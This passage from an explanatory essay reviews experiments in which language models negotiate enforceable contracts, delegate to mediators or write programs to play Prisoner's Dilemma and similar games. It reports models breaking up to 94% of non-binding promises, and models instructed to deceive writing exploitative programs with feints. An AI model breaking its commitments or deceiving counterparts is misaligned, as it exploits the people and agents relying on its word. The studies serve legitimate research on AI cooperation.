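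The court's job also becomes easier, because it only has to decide whether the code that ran is the code the player disclosed, not what the code means. For this it needs a reliable record from the machine. The same approach would work for the two companies, which could agree to pay damages if the inspection records attached to their affidavit turned out to be false. But this contract doesn't make the code easier to understand. The owner of a neural network could disclose the correct weights and pay no penalty, even if the other side couldn't tell what the network would do.

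Another way to combine the two approaches is to include a short program in the contract and have each party promise to do whatever it returns. The court runs the program, compares the result with what the party did, and imposes a penalty if they differ. This removes most arguments about interpretation, but the court still has to establish the facts and collect any penalty.

In a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, an ordinary contract to cooperate would work as well as a program. A program is more useful when the right action depends on complicated conditions or on chance. In the fight-or-relinquish game, the contract could name one public source of random numbers, so that the parties take turns and get 5 each on average. The party told to relinquish gets 0 by complying and 2 by fighting, so the expected penalty for disobeying must be at least 2.

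This arrangement also removes the need to interpret a neural network's weights. The network's owner promises that the network will act as the short program requires, and pays if it doesn't. The other side can read the short program instead of the weights, but must again rely on the court and on the owner's ability to pay.

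## Experiments with language models that sign contracts or submit programs

The theorems about contracts and programs assume players who make no mistakes. Language models can now write both contracts and programs, but they are fallible, so researchers have begun to test whether the models find the cooperative arrangements that the theorems allow.

### Payments that the players agree on

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, in which each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The other three were a game in which three players could pay into a common pot, one in which two sellers could undercut each other's prices, and one in which an investor could entrust money to somebody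 who might not share the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. The actions had neutral labels to make the games harder to recognise, but Gemini still identified the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs. Without any means of commitment, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time, except in the common-pot game, where it contributed about one time in five.

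In the contract version, the models went through four steps:

1. Each model proposed a contract that set a payment for each action. A player who took an action with a positive number would receive that many points from the others, and a negative number meant that the player would pay.
2. The models voted on the proposals, and each could approve as many as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random.
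3. Each model decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.
4. The models chose their actions, knowing whether the contract was in force.

The signatures matter because, as Jackson and Wilkie showed, payments that each player promises alone do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose the winning contract pays 2 points for cooperating. The Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes this game:

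| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only Row cooperates, Column pays Row 2 and keeps 1 of its 3 points, so Row ends up with 2 instead of nothing. A player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in earlier sections, the payment would have to exceed 2, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator.

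The models often found contracts of this kind. Their proposals made cooperation weakly dominant 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% of the time in the common-pot game. In the investment game, which was harder, Claude's proposals worked 83% of the time, but the other models' proposals worked only half to two-thirds of the time. Because the models voted on proposals, one good proposal was often enough.

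### How contracts compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues also tested repetition, reputation and mediation. With repetition, the same players faced each other throughout, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. With reputation, players changed partners but could see what each new partner had done before. With mediation, players could delegate to a mediator, which followed a published plan and played for anyone who delegated to it. As with contracts, the models proposed the mediators and voted on them.

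The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
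| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, contracts, mediators and repetition can all support full cooperation in these games, so the differences in the first column come from how well the models used these mechanisms. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. With contracts, for example, all the players could refuse to sign and then defect.

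The mediator resembles the flexible lawyers of Kalai and colleagues. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good plan for the mediator is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating to it is much like submitting a short program that cooperates only with its own copy, except that the mediator counts how many players have delegated instead of reading code. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which largely explains why mediators did worse than contracts at first. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but randomized anyway to stay unpredictable.

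To simulate users who switch to whichever model earns more, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those with above-average payoffs. Without any mechanism, this drove out the more cooperative models. With contracts, mediators or repetition, it drove out the models that handled the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost universal. Contracts then had almost no advantage over repetition, which needs no enforcer. But the models did not learn during the simulation, and nobody could introduce a new model designed to exploit the others.

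Contracts also moved points from some models to others. In the common-pot game, Claude averaged about 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have gotten if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have gotten under full cooperation. These averages are uncertain because each combination of models played only three times and Claude's results varied widely, but they suggest that a contract can raise the total while leaving one of the signers worse off.

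No model could break a signed contract, because Tewolde and colleagues define a contract as a change to the game's payoffs, and the software adds and subtracts the agreed payments. They give no separate argument for assuming perfect enforcement. The assumption lets researchers study whether models can write and accept good contracts without also modelling a court. But the result depends heavily on enforcement. If the software collected the 2-point payment only half the time, the payment would be worth 1 point on average, and defecting would score as well as cooperating.

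### Contracts in code and contracts in ordinary language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares binding contracts with promises that players can break. In its game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 tiles from one corner to the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the same colour as the tile. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

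The 80 boards differ in which players need help to reach the goal. On 20 of them, neither player needs help, on another 20 both do, and on the remaining 40 only the blue player does. Six models played, usually against copies of themselves, with instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would gain.

In the main version of the game, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's later steps, but can refuse when payment is due. Keeping a promise lowers the player's score by 5 points per chip, so a player who no longer needs help has a reason to break it. Without contracts, the models broke an average of 32% of the promises that came due. Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, Llama Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23%, Qwen-3-235B 39%, Llama Scout 53% and Qwen-3-30B 94%.

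The researchers then let the models negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move. A coded tile contract listed the tiles each player would pay for, and the software took the chips automatically. If the player who owed a chip didn't have one, that player's score fell to zero. In a natural-language tile contract, the whole negotiation served as the contract. Before each move, another language model read the conversation and judged whether the agreement covered the move. In a points contract, also written in code, a player promised to give the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

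The table gives the averages for all six models on all the boards:

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players reached the goal | Non-binding promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Points, in code | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Tiles, in code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Tiles, in natural language | 75% | 57% | 33% |

Coded tile contracts helped the most, but they did not make the models much more honest. The models still broke 29% of the promises they made outside the contract, though they made 38% fewer such arrangements because the contract already covered many of the tiles they needed.

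How much the contracts helped depended on the board. When both players could reach the goal alone, joint scores were high with all the contracts. When each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded tile contract and 46% with a natural-language one. When only the blue player needed help, coded tile contracts raised that player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the red player's. Both players beat the scores they could have gotten alone in only 6% of these games, so the red player usually had little reason to sign.

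In a further experiment on these unequal boards, two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated points contracts. The stronger player, red, secured a net promise of 12.9 points when both sides could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when neither could.

### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

Mistaken approvals by the judge do not appear to explain why the natural-language contracts failed. The researchers checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved and found only three mistakes, each of which confused a tile with a nearby one. The check covered only approved moves, so it could not reveal cases in which the judge wrongly refused to apply a contract.

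The researchers found a different problem on the boards where each player needed the other. Both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game, but the two players together needed help with four, so they still had to make further arrangements during play. They proposed 3.0 of these per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts. Models that declined to trade also pointed to their contract more often when it was in natural language (94% of cases) than when it was in code (74%). The models seem to have relied too heavily on agreements that did not cover everything they needed.

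The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether courts or programs handle differences in wording better. Nobody gave the judge two wordings of the same contract to see whether it treated them alike. The experiment does suggest that players can misjudge how much a contract covers even when the judge reads it correctly.

### When a binding contract is worth most

Coded tile contracts helped less when players could exchange chips immediately. They raised the joint score from 81% to 84% of the maximum in that version of the game, and from 77% to 89% when players had to rely on promises. This would be expected if the contracts work by protecting a player who has to perform first. With immediate exchange, natural-language contracts lowered the joint score to 73%.

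In games between different models on boards where each needed the other, Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 points without a contract when it moved first, and GPT-4.1 averaged only 3.2. Qwen accepted GPT-4.1's help, reached the goal and kept just 6 of its 102 promises. With a coded tile contract, which stopped Qwen from breaking its promises, both models scored higher, with Qwen averaging 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaging 48.5.

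A points contract is closer to an incentive contract, because it rewards a result and leaves the player free to choose how to act. Suppose Blue needs one red chip to reach the goal and promises Red 10 points if Blue gets there. Red loses 5 points by spending the chip on that step and gains 10, so Red should spend it. The contracts had some effect of this kind. On boards where one player controlled the last tiles before the goal, that player broke 21% of its promises with a points contract and 30% without one. Overall, though, points contracts hardly changed the joint score.

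Coded contracts that required particular payments did better than those that rewarded success, at least in the main version of the game. With immediate exchange, points contracts were the best kind on boards where each player needed the other. Models using them reached 95% of the maximum joint score, compared with 93% without any contract.

Enforcement is unusually easy in CT-Bench because everything the coded contracts govern happens inside the software, as with a smart contract that handles only money on its own blockchain. Most of the models played each board only once with each kind of contract. GPT-4.1 played each combination five times, and its results varied more between runs with natural-language contracts than with coded ones.

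### Whether language models understand programs

Letting players read each other's programs helps only if they understand them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested a language model's understanding on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

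The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Replacing the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so the model was not just relying on names such as "Tit for Tat". Some smaller models did worse than random guessing at first but improved when they had to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80%. Programs that randomize were harder to predict than deterministic ones.

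An accuracy of 88% might be enough to deter cheating in a game played once. Suppose each player cooperates if it judges the other's program to be cooperative, and misjudges both cooperative and defecting programs 12% of the time. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, two such players average about 2.87 each, and a player who submits a defecting program against one of them averages 1.48. But this calculation assumes that cheaters are no harder to recognise than the programs in the test. The people who wrote those programs were not trying to fool a language model, and the test involved only one very simple opponent.

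### What kinds of programs they wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model each wrote a Python program, which received the other program's code before playing. Before writing a new program, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and the results. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in earlier sections, repeated ten times per program. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

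The researchers gave the model one of three goals: to maximize its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or to do so using deception where that helped. A second language model classified the programs. Models told not to deceive or exploit mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied parts of the opponent's program. Models told to use deception where it helped made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints more than occasionally. Models told only to maximize their payoff mixed exploitation and defence.

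Attempts at exploitation had limited success. All three types of model earned the most against cooperative models, but the cooperative models lost only a moderate amount, and the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents.

The models adapted to each other as well. After the first round, about 90% of the programs showed some connection to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves used the opponent's code much less than in the first round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and increasingly resembled tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, they became more complex. One deceptive program looked a move ahead by simulating its opponent's reply, but it modeled the opponent as a simple greedy player.

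This makes the experiment weak evidence for cooperation through program equilibrium. Tit for tat relies on repeated play, since a game played once has no earlier move to copy. To cooperate safely in a one-shot game, a program has to get information from the opponent's code, and Kimi-K2's programs largely stopped doing this when they had a history of moves to use instead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximized their payoff took over. The researchers call such stable populations approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions, and a true program equilibrium has to withstand a switch to any other program. They also assumed that players can read all of each other's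 code, whereas Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information their programs had.

### Writing a reply to the opponent's program

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model, o4-mini, read the opponent's program and write the best program it could in reply. They ran that program and gave the model any errors and the resulting score, and the model revised the program. The other player then did the same, and the two kept taking turns.

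The method quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games where both players always receive the same payoff. It was less reliable in a task where two players had to gather food together on a grid. Scores varied widely and fell in later stages, so it kept the best pair of programs it had found. Some programs contained errors and would not run.

None of these tasks gives a player a reason to cheat, and the method would probably not produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. The language model reads the opponent's code, but the program it writes does not, so that program cannot punish a defector and the best reply to it is to defect. Perfect replies would therefore lead both players to defect, as Howard had noticed. Lin and colleagues present the method as a practical form of program equilibrium, but to support cooperation in this dilemma, the submitted program itself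 has to react to the other player's text.

### The gap between these contracts and a delegate's pay

Fershtman and colleagues analysed delegation games, in which each principal signs a separate contract with its own delegate. The other principal can see this contract but is not a party to it. Neither contract experiment tested this arrangement. The players in both experiments make contracts with each other, under which they pay each other for their actions in *CoopEval* and owe each other chips or points in CT-Bench.

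A good contract in *CoopEval* makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, so the models don't have to predict each other. Under the invented pay rule used earlier, delegates cooperate only if they expect the other side to cooperate. The success of the *CoopEval* contracts therefore doesn't show that language models would cooperate as delegates. Enforcement also differs, because a player who does not receive an agreed payment has a reason to complain, while a principal and a delegate may both prefer to rewrite their contract in secret.

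The language models also had no wages separate from the game's payoffs. Their instructions told them to maximize their own points, so each was both principal and delegate. To test a delegation contract, researchers would have to give each model a pay rule that differed from its principal's payoff and show that rule to the other side.

None of the four studies compares enforced contracts with readable programs on the same games. Their scores cannot be compared across studies either, because the studies used different models and rules. Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts on a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had each pair of programs play it ten times. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better at writing both contracts and programs. Tewolde and colleagues list program games among the mechanisms their test could cover in future.
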